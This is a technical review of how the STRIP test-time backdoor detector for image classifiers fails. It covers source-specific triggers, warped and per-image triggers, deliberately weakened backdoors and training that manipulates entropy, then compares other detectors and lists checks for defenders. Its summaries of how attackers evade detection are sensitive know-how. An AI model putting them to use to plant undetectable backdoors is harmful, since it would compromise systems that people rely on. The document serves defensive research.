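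Tang and colleagues explain the effect through the model's representation of an image, the list of numbers it computes just before the final layer. An input-agnostic trigger dominates this representation, so triggered images form a group separate from ordinary images of the target class. With a source-specific trigger, the representation also depends on the source class, and triggered images overlap with ordinary images of the target class. Blending adds features of another class, which weakens the link between the trigger and the source class.

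An all-to-all backdoor should be even harder for STRIP to detect. Blending a 2 that has the square with a 5 pulls the prediction towards 3 and 6, while the same blend without the square pulls it towards 2 and 5. The prediction is split between two classes either way, so the entropy should be about the same. This follows from the definition of the backdoor. Gao and colleagues mention all-to-all attacks as similar to source-specific ones but did not test STRIP on them.

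### How often the trigger has to fire

A simple calculation shows how many copies can lose the trigger's effect before STRIP misses the input. Suppose a copy has an entropy of 0.05 bits if the trigger fires, meaning that the model predicts the target class because of it, and 1.0 bit if it does not. If the trigger fires on a share f of the copies, the score is

$$H = 0.05f + 1.0(1-f) = 1 - 0.95f$$

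With a threshold of 0.28 bits, the one for a 1% FRR in the CIFAR-10 model with the small patch, STRIP flags the input only if

$$f \ge \frac{1 - 0.28}{0.95} \approx 0.76$$

The trigger therefore has to fire on at least 76 of 100 copies for STRIP to detect the input. The two entropies are illustrative, and real copies have many values in between. Accepting more false alarms lowers the number of copies on which the trigger must fire. If the clean scores follow a normal distribution with that model's mean and standard deviation, the threshold for a 5% FRR is about 0.48 bits, and the trigger needs to fire on only 55% of the copies. At a 20% FRR, the threshold is about 0.72 bits, and the trigger needs to fire on about 30%.

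The share f depends on how many source classes there are. As a rough and rather pessimistic rule, assume that the trigger fires only if the overlay shows a source class or the target class. With ten equally common classes and 100 copies, the illustration gives these results:

| Source classes | Average share of copies on which the trigger fires | Triggered inputs flagged at 1% FRR |
|---|---|---|
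| 1 | 20% | practically none |
| 5 | 60% | less than 0.1% |
| 6 | 70% | 11% |
| 7 | 80% | 87% |
| 8 | 90% | practically all |

The rule is pessimistic because the input always contributes some features of its own source class, which may be enough to activate the trigger even when the overlay doesn't help. But the table shows that detection can change abruptly with the number of source classes. STRIP can do well in a test where the trigger works on seven of ten classes even if it is nearly useless against a trigger that works on only one.

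### The 2019 experiment

Gao and colleagues ran one test on a source-specific trigger, using a small patch on CIFAR-10 images. The target class was horse, and the seven source classes were airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog and frog. The patch was not supposed to work on ship or truck images.

The backdoored model classified 85.56% of clean images correctly. The patch had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 98.20% on the source classes. It also caused the model to classify 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks as horses, so the model had learned to restrict the trigger to the source classes, though imperfectly.

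Gao and colleagues then computed entropy scores for 2,000 clean images and 2,000 triggered images from the source classes, and the two distributions clearly differed. They conclude that a defender who has a set of triggered images could probably use this difference to detect the attack offline, but that STRIP appears ineffective under its own threat model, which assumes the defender has no triggered images. They leave the problem to future work.

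Triggered examples would help a defender choose a threshold, but the distributions for clean and triggered images would still overlap, so any threshold would miss some triggered images or flag some clean ones.

Gao and colleagues report no FAR for this experiment, although the usual procedure would have produced one. They also say that images with extremely low entropy are more likely to carry the trigger. If so, an ordinary threshold would have caught at least some of the triggered images, and the result may be better than "ineffective" suggests.

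The test is also an easy case for the detector. Eight of the ten classes are source classes or the target, so about 80% of random overlays should help the trigger work or at least not interfere with it. Adding the ships and trucks on which the patch worked anyway brings the share to about 83%, so the trigger is input-agnostic for most practical purposes. An attacker who wants one employee to pass as another, or one kind of traffic sign to be misread, needs only one source class, and the test provides little evidence about whether STRIP would detect that kind of attack.

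### Measurements with a single source class

Tang and colleagues tested STRIP's released code on triggers with one source class, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. The table shows the share of clean images STRIP flagged (FRR) when it was set to miss 5% or 1% of triggered images (FAR). Flagging images at random would give FRRs of 95% and 99%.

| Dataset and trigger | FRR needed for 5% FAR | FRR needed for 1% FAR |
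|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, input-agnostic | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, one source class | 21.6% | 71.8% |
| GTSRB, input-agnostic | 1.82% | 4.66% |
| GTSRB, one source class | 75.4% | 95.7% |

On GTSRB, STRIP was only slightly better than chance. The detector worked properly on input-agnostic triggers, so the kind of trigger probably caused the decline.

Tang and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the number of classes. A random overlay belongs to the source class about one time in 10 on CIFAR-10 and about one time in 43 on GTSRB. Their explanation fits the calculation above, but two datasets are too few to prove it, and the models and backdoor training also differed.

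The high FRR makes the CIFAR-10 result less encouraging. If the clean scores were spread as in the original CIFAR-10 model, an FRR of 21.6% would put the threshold at about 0.73 bits, and STRIP would catch a trigger that fires on only 28% of blended copies. At the 1% FRR used in most STRIP experiments, the trigger would have to fire on 76% of copies to be caught. Tang and colleagues don't report the FAR at 1% FRR, and their table shows only that it is above 5%.

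They also tested *SentiNet*, which pastes the suspicious region onto clean images. Even though they gave it the exact location of the trigger, its FRR was 82.6% on GTSRB and 85.9% on CIFAR-10 at a FAR of 5%. Pasting a trigger onto an image of another class removes the source class completely, while blending keeps part of it. This may be why STRIP did much better than *SentiNet* on CIFAR-10.

Later papers often repeat, without new evidence, that STRIP fails on source-specific triggers. *CASSOCK* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) cites Tang and colleagues for this and does not test STRIP. It does find that triggers work more often outside the source classes as the number of source classes grows, which is another reason to regard the seven-class test as easy. *NTD* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2021) rates STRIP as limited to certain types of backdoor, also without testing it. Yansong Gao, the first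 author of the STRIP paper, is an author of both papers, so he seems to accept the criticism.

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) independently tested STRIP in malware detection. STRIP's AUC was 0.801 on an ordinary backdoor, but 0.486 and 0.396 on selective backdoors meant to protect only one malware family. Even on the ordinary backdoor, STRIP missed 97% of inputs with the trigger at an FRR of 3%.

In *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2021) poisoned some CIFAR-10 models with images from one class and others with images from every class except the target. STRIP caught at most 13.3% of triggered images in the first group and 15.6% in the second, while flagging 5% to 6% of clean images. They describe no training that taught the models to ignore the trigger on other classes, so the triggers in the first group may have worked widely,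 as in the traffic-sign experiment with 54.6%. STRIP also missed over 99% of images with a white three-by-three square, an opaque patch with an ASR of 95%, even in the model poisoned from all classes, so these results aren't suited to measuring the effect of source classes. They gave the input a blend weight of 0.5, which may have faded the square too much.

None of these tests varied the number of source classes while keeping everything else the same. Measuring the FAR at a 1% FRR on CIFAR-10 for each number of source classes from one to nine would show whether detection changes as abruptly as the calculation suggests. The STRIP-ViTA paper doesn't test source-specific triggers on text or audio, because Gao and colleagues considered them outside their threat model.

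### Whether such triggers can be left out

Gao and colleagues give two reasons for leaving source-specific triggers out of scope. An attacker who wants to target particular inputs might prefer adversarial examples, which don't require access to the training data or the model's weights. Source-specific backdoors are also harder to plant in some settings, such as federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and an attacker can't alter the images of classes that belong to other participants.

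The comparison with adversarial examples is weak because the attacker can reuse a source-specific trigger on any image of the source class. Tang and colleagues give the example of a crooked system administrator misidentified by a face-recognition system as the chief executive. That attacker needs the trigger to work on just one person.

The restriction can even help the attacker. Wang, Gao and colleagues point out that if any glasses resembling the trigger can activate an input-agnostic backdoor, innocent users will sometimes set it off and expose it. A trigger limited to one person avoids most of these accidents.

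The argument that these attacks are difficult has more support. In a face-recognition test by Wang, Gao and colleagues, an existing kind of source-specific backdoor had an attack success rate of only 48.7% when the trigger never worked on other people, although their own version reached 86.1%. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* did not test all-to-all attacks on five datasets because they had too few images per class for the attacks to succeed.

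But a "harder" attack can still be common and practical. Tang and colleagues needed about as many poisoned images as earlier attacks, and Gao and colleagues reached 98.20% themselves, apparently without much trouble. The federated learning example also doesn't fit STRIP's threat model, in which the attacker can alter training images of any class.

Gao and colleagues reasonably concentrated on the most common attack in the first paper, and they stated this limit openly. Their follow-up assumes that an attacker will always want an input-agnostic trigger, which is less reasonable. The people who could benefit from a source-specific trigger, such as an employee who wants more access, are among those a face-recognition system is supposed to stop. A defender who relies on STRIP should therefore consider whether an attacker would gain from a trigger that works on a single class.

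### Scoring the overlays class by class

If overlays of other classes weaken the trigger, using only source-class overlays should help. Tang and colleagues tried this, giving STRIP an advantage by assuming the defender knew the source class. For a FAR of 5%, the necessary FRR fell from 21.6% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.4% to 54.2% on GTSRB. For a FAR of 1%, it fell to 39.4% on CIFAR-10 and 66.6% on GTSRB. Source-class overlays clearly help, but not enough for practical use. Tang and colleagues think combining two images destroys some of the source-class features even when both images belong to that class.

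Some of the remaining false alarms may be avoidable. Clean images of the source class are blended only with others of the same class, so they keep their label and get a low score. If the clean CIFAR-10 test images were spread evenly over the ten classes, those images could account for up to 10 of the 11.3 percentage points. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes, they can account for only a small part of the 54.2%. A defender could skip the test whenever the model already assigns the input to the source class, because a successful attack would have given it a different label.

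A real defender doesn't know the source class and would have to try them all. For each class other than the predicted one, the defender would blend the input only with images of that class and compute the entropy score, then flag the input if the lowest score is below a threshold. This requires labels for the held-out clean set, or at least the model's own predictions, and enough images in each class.

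The number of model runs per input grows with the number of classes. With 100 copies per class, ten classes require 900 runs and 43 classes require 4,200. At the 0.155 ms per additional image estimated earlier for the GTSRB model, 4,200 runs would take about 0.65 seconds.

Sorting the usual 100 copies by overlay class and averaging within each group would avoid these runs, but with ten classes, each average would rest on only about ten copies. The lowest of nine such noisy averages is often low by chance. For the illustrative detector from the section on the number of copies, the 1% threshold for the lowest average would fall to about zero, so the test would flag almost nothing. With 100 copies per class, the threshold would be about 0.19 bits, assuming that an input's scores under different overlay classes differ only by chance. For the test to flag the input, the trigger would then have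 to fire on about 85% of the copies with source-class overlays, instead of 76% of all copies.

Tang and colleagues tested only the favourable case in which the defender knows the source class, not this full search. Even that case produced many false alarms, so the full search is unlikely to work well on a task with many classes, such as traffic signs. It might be worth trying on a task with few classes.

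### Cheaper changes that still need testing

Two settings could help without extra model runs. Giving the input more weight in the blend preserves more of both the trigger and the source class, but also lowers the scores of clean inputs. Overlays from an unrelated dataset don't show any of the classes on which the model has learned to ignore the trigger, so they may interfere with the trigger less. Gao and colleagues tried such overlays only with input-agnostic triggers. A defender can test both settings on a copy of the model with a planted source-specific backdoor.

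Even when the scores of clean and triggered inputs overlap too much to judge a single input, an operator may still detect an attack by counting how many inputs STRIP flags. Suppose STRIP normally flags 5% of clean inputs. Out of 1,000 clean inputs with the same label, it would flag 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. If 100 of the 1,000 were triggered and STRIP flagged a hypothetical 40% of those, the expected total would rise to 85. The operator would then have good reason to inspect that class, although 60 of the 100 triggered inputs would already have passed. Counting can't help if the attacker uses the trigger only once or twice. The operator also has to compare against clean inputs of the same class, since some classes naturally have lower scores than others.

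### Looking inside the model

Tang and colleagues propose a different detector, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer (SCAn), which uses the model's representations instead of its class probabilities. It assumes that each representation is the sum of a part that identifies the class and a part that reflects variation, such as lighting or pose, and that this variation follows the same distribution in every class. SCAn estimates the variation from clean images. If two groups with different identities fit the images assigned to a class much better than one group does, the class probably contains triggered images.

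To check inputs one at a time, SCAn adds each new image to its predicted class and repeats the split. It flags the image if the class looks contaminated and the image falls into the group with fewer clean examples. With 1,000 clean images for the estimates, its FRR was 0.32% on GTSRB and 0.47% on CIFAR-10 at a FAR of 5% against the source-specific triggers that defeated STRIP.

SCAn needs access to the model's internals, so it can't protect a customer who only receives predictions. Tang and colleagues estimate that about 50 triggered images have to arrive before SCAn reliably detects further ones. An attacker who needs only one triggered input to work would probably succeed, whereas STRIP can in principle stop the first one.

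Li, Xiang and colleagues avoid this start-up problem by first reconstructing the trigger. They stamp it on clean images of each class and record the model's activations. When the model assigns an incoming image to the target class, they flag it if its activations look more like those of triggered images from another class than those of ordinary target-class images. On models poisoned from a single source class, this caught 98% to 99% of triggered images without flagging any clean image of the target class, and it identified the correct source class for 77% to 86% of them.

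Those results assume that the trigger has been reconstructed correctly, which is the difficult step for a truly source-specific backdoor. Neural Cleanse looks for a change that works on all classes, but a source-specific trigger works only on some. A defender can instead search every ordered pair of source and target classes, as *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* does, but this takes 90 searches for ten classes and 1,806 for 43. When Wang, Gao and colleagues extended Neural Cleanse to pairs of classes, it detected only 41% of CIFAR-10 models and 46% of GTSRB models with an ordinary source-specific backdoor. If the search finds no trigger, a detector that depends on it cannot run.

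### Asking a second model

The detector in *NTD* works without determining when a trigger fires. Li, Ma and colleagues reason that a trigger works only on a model that has learned it, so a separate model from another source should be unaffected. The deployed model predicts a class for the input. The separate model, which is publicly available and trained on a similar task, then extracts features from the input and from a few clean images of that class. If the input's features differ too much from those of the clean images, the detector flags the input.

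If a triggered photo of one person receives another person's label, the second model should detect that the faces don't match, whether or not the trigger would have worked on anyone else. The method should therefore apply equally to input-agnostic, source-specific and all-to-all backdoors.

The experiments don't test this directly. Li, Ma and colleagues assumed that every trigger works and every clean input gets the right label, and tested only the feature comparison. The FAR was about 2% for faces, with thresholds set for a 1% FRR, and 1.6% to 4.4% for traffic signs, with thresholds set for a 5% FRR. In use, the detector would also flag many clean inputs that the deployed model misclassifies, because they don't resemble their predicted class either. These alarms could be useful, but they would raise the FRR.

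Similar classes are the method's main weakness. In a test with ten kinds of animal, it missed 1.2% of triggered images labelled as elephants but 23.5% of those labelled as dogs, with an intended false rejection rate (FRR) of 6% for both. Because horses, cattle, sheep and dogs share many features, the researchers compared each of them only with the other six animals when setting thresholds. The published rates therefore may not apply to a trigger that makes a model classify horses as cattle. This matters more for source-specific backdoors, because an attacker may need to target only one pair of similar classes. A defender can measure the similarity between important pairs before relying on the detector.

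The second model adds little delay if the features of the clean images are computed in advance. A check against 20 clean images then took 58 ms on a laptop, compared with 776 ms otherwise. However, the defender needs labelled clean images of every class to be protected and a second model that can tell those classes apart. Such models are easy to find for faces, traffic signs and common objects, but may not exist for a factory's own categories of defective parts.

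## Backdoors and models that leave no low-entropy signal

STRIP misses many source-specific triggers because blending weakens the class features that these triggers depend on. The entropy score can also stay high because blending destroys the trigger itself, because the attacker has deliberately weakened the backdoor, or because training has changed how the model responds to blended images. Some models without any such tampering give uncertain predictions on all inputs. A defender can detect some of these problems, but not all, from the scores of clean inputs.

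### Warped images

WaNet, the attack on which STRIP did no better than guessing in the tests described earlier, warps an image instead of adding a patch to it. It shifts pixels slightly and smoothly, so a round sign may end up not quite round. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) reports attack success rates between 98.8% and 99.9% on four image datasets. The researchers also asked 40 people to pick out the warped images among pictures of traffic signs. The participants got 28% of their answers wrong, even though the researchers had explained the attack to them.

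The trigger is not fragile in general. When Nguyen and Tran photographed 50 warped images from a screen with a phone, 96% of them still reached the target class. Blending does a different kind of damage. In a warped image, each pixel is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original, so warping is a linear operation. If W is the warp, x the original image and t the overlay, warping a blend of the two gives

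$$W(\alpha x + \beta t) = \alpha W(x) + \beta W(t)$$

STRIP's perturbed copy is instead

$$\alpha W(x) + \beta t$$

The overlay in this copy is not warped, so the model's input mixes bent and straight edges. The backdoor also responds to one particular warp. With other, random warps, the CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of images correctly, almost as many as the 94.2% without warping. A half-warped mixture is therefore unlikely to trigger the backdoor.

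Nguyen and Tran give essentially this explanation, that blending breaks the warp, and report that their backdoored models have entropy scores in the same range as models without a backdoor. They show this only in a plot, but later measurements agree. *(A)iSpy* (2026) gives the share of images that STRIP flagged in models with a strengthened WaNet backdoor and in models without a backdoor:

| Dataset | No backdoor: warped images flagged | No backdoor: clean images flagged | Backdoor: warped images flagged | Backdoor: clean images flagged |
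|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3% | 62.4% | 15.5% | 52.8% |
| ImageNet | 14.4% | 60.4% | 16.3% | 61.7% |

STRIP flagged about the same share of warped images whether or not the model had a backdoor, so its score did not respond to the backdoor. The threshold was far too high for these models, since it flagged more than half of the clean images. But a better threshold would not help, because warped images tended to score higher than clean ones. This is probably because the slight distortion makes any model's predictions a little less confident.

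Reversing the test to flag high scores would detect distorted images but would not show whether the model has a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, it would catch 88.5% of warped images in the backdoored model, but it would also flag 31.2% of clean ones. In the model without a backdoor, where warped images are harmless, it would still flag 89.5% of them.

A defender who runs STRIP on a model with this backdoor sees normal scores on clean inputs and no unusual alarms. The remedy is a perturbation that keeps the pixels in place. Changing the brightness, as SCALE-UP does, should preserve a warp. *IBD-PSC* scales the model's parameters instead of changing the image, but it needs access to the weights.

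### Patterns computed for each image

Some attacks compute a different pattern for every image. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) reports an attack success rate above 99% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. A pattern made for one image usually fails on another: with mismatched patterns, the models still classified 95.3% of digits, 88.2% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 96.8% of traffic signs correctly. Nguyen and Tran report that their models evade STRIP, possibly because blending alters the image that the pattern was made for and the pattern stops working.

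In the later *IBD-PSC* tests, STRIP detected this attack very well on CIFAR-10 but did barely better than guessing on larger photographs. A perturbed copy still contains the whole pattern and a fainter version of the original image, which may be enough of a match to trigger the backdoor in some models. Mismatched patterns also lowered accuracy most on CIFAR-10, by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 on MNIST and 2.5 on GTSRB. If part of that drop came from patterns that triggered the backdoor on the wrong image, the CIFAR-10 backdoor was less specific than intended and so easier for STRIP to detect. This is only a guess, because the two papers trained separate models.

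*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) reports that its triggers produce much higher entropy than older attacks on ImageNet and a celebrity-face dataset. However, it describes the score as the entropy of the average prediction, which also rises when predictions differ between blended copies, so the result doesn't establish how the triggers would score under STRIP's own formula.

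A defender can't tell from scores on clean inputs whether a model has a backdoor of this kind. Running STRIP at two or three blend weights makes the trigger pattern more likely to survive blending in at least one test, but each extra test adds false alarms. Two tests with an FRR of 1% each can flag up to 2% of clean inputs.

### Faint triggers and triggers over the subject

Blending can also destroy a fixed trigger pattern. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) reports that STRIP missed some images with low-intensity triggers because the overlay erased the trigger and left entropy scores similar to those of clean images. But Gao and colleagues caught 99.9% of images with a patch that was 90% transparent. Different blend weights could explain the disagreement. Instead of blending images, the 2021 paper's detector adds a universal adversarial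 perturbation, a single faint pattern that changes a model's predictions on many different images but hardly affects the trigger.

STRIP can detect triggers that overlap the main content of an image. In the original experiments, it detected a heart as large as the digit image and a Hello Kitty image that covered the whole photograph. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), a survey, therefore goes too far in stating as a general rule that STRIP works if the trigger sits in a corner and fails if it overlaps the main content. The rule makes more sense for handwritten digits, whose corners are almost always black, because adding a second digit leaves a white square in the corner untouched but changes a mark in the middle. In photographs, an overlay changes the corners as much as the centre.

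Whether the trigger remains after blending seems to matter more than its position or size. *STEP* (2026), a paper on audio backdoors, reports that STRIP reaches an AUROC of 99.97% against a steady tone and 100% against a natural sound in a speaker-recognition model. These triggers are sounds added to the speech, and adding another recording leaves them in place.

### Backdoors that usually fail

Gao and colleagues argue that weakening a backdoor makes it less reliable, and that reliability is its main advantage for the attacker. They cite their test with faint patches, where "lowering the chance of being detected by STRIP sacrifices an attacker's success rate". The test gives little support for a trade-off, since neither the attack success rate nor the false acceptance rate changed by more than 0.1 percentage points.

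The argument is convincing for some attacks. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't control the exact picture a car's camera takes, so a sticker that works one time in twenty is of little use. The argument is less convincing when the attacker chooses the exact input, such as a photo uploaded to a website.

*Low-ASR Backdoors* considers a malicious supplier who deliberately weakens the backdoor before delivery and keeps a copy of the model. The supplier can test triggered inputs on that copy and submit only those that work, so the average success rate matters much less. If each triggered image has an independent 5% chance of working, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 60 candidates will succeed.

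In the paper's experiments, the scores of clean and triggered images overlapped when the ASR was low. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a triggered image on which the backdoor fails is practically a clean image. Defenders need to know whether STRIP would catch the few that succeed, but the paper plots the scores of all triggered images together, which doesn't show this directly. Weakened triggers also stopped working much sooner as the perturbation got stronger, so STRIP would probably miss many of the successful inputs too.

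The paper also reports that when the weakened backdoor failed on a triggered image, the image needed much less extra manipulation to reach the target class than an ordinary image did in a clean model. This suggests that part of the backdoor remained. But the comparison changes both the image and the model. An attacker who manipulates each image individually is also close to making adversarial examples, which don't require a backdoor. The experiments cover only image classifiers and one way of weakening a backdoor.

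A weakened backdoor leaves the clean scores looking normal. Limiting how often a user can submit inputs doesn't help much either, because the attacker searches for working inputs on their own copy of the model. Further training on the defender's own data might help, since inputs that worked on the attacker's copy may fail on the changed model. *Low-ASR Backdoors* doesn't test this, and in the *RAP* experiments on text, ordinary backdoors survived such training. *NTD* uses a second, independent model to compare each input with clean images of its predicted class. This is more promising because it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works.

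### Training that changes the scores

An attacker who controls the training can also manipulate the entropy directly. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model, with the large patch as the trigger, so that its predictions would have as much entropy on blended triggered images as on blended clean ones. The ASR was 99.95%, and the model classified 86.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 87.3% for the ordinary backdoored model with the same patch. The accuracy would not have exposed the attack, and neither would a threshold on the entropy score, because the scores of clean and triggered images overlapped.

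But the training also raised the scores of clean images, which were now always above 3.0 bits, close to the ten-class maximum of 3.32. In the ordinary backdoored model, clean images averaged 1.11 bits with a standard deviation of 0.31, so 3.0 is about six standard deviations above that average. A prediction split evenly between eight of the ten classes has an entropy of 3 bits, so the model's predictions were close to uniform on every blended image, although it classified unblended ones normally. The scores also no longer followed a normal distribution, and Gao and colleagues saw the same anomaly on traffic signs.

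This lets the defender run a check before the first attack, without any triggered inputs. They compute the scores of clean inputs and compare them with log₂ M, the maximum for M classes. A person has to look at the result, because a program that sets the threshold automatically would put it above 3 bits here and then run as usual. The 1% thresholds in the original experiments were between 0.02 and 0.38 bits.

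The level of the scores is a better warning sign than the shape of their distribution. Clean scores can depart from a normal distribution without any manipulation, as they did in one of the speech models. Scores clustered near an upper limit are also unlikely to be distributed symmetrically.

High clean scores may come from a bug rather than an attacker's tampering, so the first step is to check for errors such as blended pixels outside the model's input range. The next step is to plot average entropy against the strength of the overlay. In an ordinary model, entropy should rise gradually as the second image becomes more visible. A sudden jump from confident predictions to near-random ones would suggest that the model has learned to treat blended images differently. Gao and colleagues did not run this test, so it is unclear how sharp the jump would be.

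*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) reports a backdoored MNIST model with no low-entropy signal. Its entropy scores for both clean and triggered inputs had nearly the same distribution as the scores for clean inputs before the attack. Normal-looking scores for clean inputs are therefore no evidence that a model is safe.

Backdoors can also avoid low entropy by having no fixed target class, as in *CUBA* (2025), or by lying dormant. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a backdoor that doesn't produce low entropy until the user quantises the model (stores its weights with less precision to save memory). A defender should therefore run STRIP on the deployed version, not only on the one the supplier delivered.

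### Models that are unsure about everything

STRIP relies on the model making confident predictions when a trigger is present, but some training methods make models less confident in general. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained for group robustness, meaning good accuracy even on groups that are rare in the training data. Its main dataset, Waterbirds, has two classes, land birds and water birds. Most pictures show land birds on land or water birds on water, and only 1.2% show a water bird on land. A model can score well on average by using the background, and group-robust training is supposed to prevent that.

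They planted a backdoor with a white square as the trigger and ran STRIP at many thresholds. No threshold caught the triggered images without also flagging clean ones. They believe the strong regularisation needed for group robustness is part of the cause. Regularisation keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, often by penalising large weights, and it leaves the model less confident. All inputs then have high entropy, with or without a trigger.

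The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The tested model's ASR was only about 20%, so the trigger failed on most of the images STRIP was supposed to catch. The task also has only two classes, which lowers the scores of clean images. Either problem could make clean and triggered images harder to tell apart. The same paper includes a group-robust model for face photographs with an ASR of 97.7%, which would have been a better test. If STRIP failed there too, the case against regularisation would be much stronger.

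A defender can recognise a generally unconfident model by checking its predictions on clean, unblended images. If the entropy of those predictions is already high, blending isn't the cause. The same check helps distinguish the model from one with manipulated scores, which should still be confident about ordinary images.

One possible remedy is to sharpen the probabilities before computing the entropy. The program raises each probability to a power k greater than 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

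$$y'_i = \frac{y_i^{\,k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} y_j^{\,k}}$$

Suppose an unconfident two-class model splits its probability 70% to 30% on a blended copy of a triggered input and 55% to 45% on a blended copy of a clean one. The entropies are 0.88 and 0.99 bits, which are hard to tell apart. Raising each probability to the power k = 4 and rescaling them to sum to one changes the entropies to 0.21 and 0.89 bits. The defender can choose k so that the model's average confidence on labelled clean data matches its accuracy. A simpler alternative is to count how many blended copies receive each label. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried neither method. Both fail if the blended copies of triggered inputs no longer favour the target class.

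### Clean inputs that survive blending

The opposite problem is a clean input that scores as low as a triggered one. In the CIFAR-10 model with the 80% transparent patch, the lowest clean score was 0.0040 bits, below the highest triggered score of 0.0172. The entropies of that clean image's 100 blended copies add up to only 0.4 bits, while a single copy has 1 bit when the model is evenly split between two classes, so the overlays hardly disturbed the model. Gao and colleagues don't describe the image, but a large, high-contrast object that is very typical of its class is a likely candidate.

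STRIP will flag such an input at any useful threshold. In this model, the threshold for an FRR of 0.5% was 0.15 bits, at which STRIP caught every triggered image but also rejected this clean one. This does little harm if such images are rare, but if they are common in one class, most of the false alarms will fall on that class.

A reviewer can usually sort out these alarms quickly by first checking whether the blended copies all received the same label. If the labels differ, the low score comes from an overconfident model rather than a trigger that controls the prediction. If they agree, the reviewer checks whether the label fits the image. A wrong label suggests a trigger, because clean inputs that keep the same label through blending are normally labeled correctly. This check misses triggered images that really belong to the target class, since the trigger doesn't change their label.

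### From symptom to likely cause

The table lists what a defender may notice, assuming that the code computes the score correctly.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scores close to log₂ M, but confident predictions on unblended images | Manipulated entropy, or an overlay that is too strong | Plot entropy against overlay strength and compare with another model for the same task |
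| High entropy on clean images even without blending | A generally unconfident model | Sharpen the probabilities or count labels, then test with a planted trigger |
| Most clean scores close to zero | Overlays that are too weak or too similar to the inputs, or an overconfident model | Change the blend weight or the overlay pool, and check whether the labels vary |
| A few clean inputs close to zero, with correct labels | Inputs that survive blending | Check whether they come from one class |
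| Several flagged inputs with the same wrong label | An input-agnostic trigger | Block the inputs and look for a feature they share |
| Users report wrong predictions on inputs with normal scores | Ordinary errors, or a trigger that STRIP can't detect | Test the inputs with other perturbations and with a second model |

The clean scores show no sign of warped images, patterns computed for each image, source-specific triggers, deliberately weakened backdoors, or training that matches the normal distribution of scores. They also show no sign of a dormant backdoor until something activates it. The only trace of these attacks may be a wrong prediction that somebody notices, so operators should keep the inputs that led to reported errors, even when STRIP has passed them.
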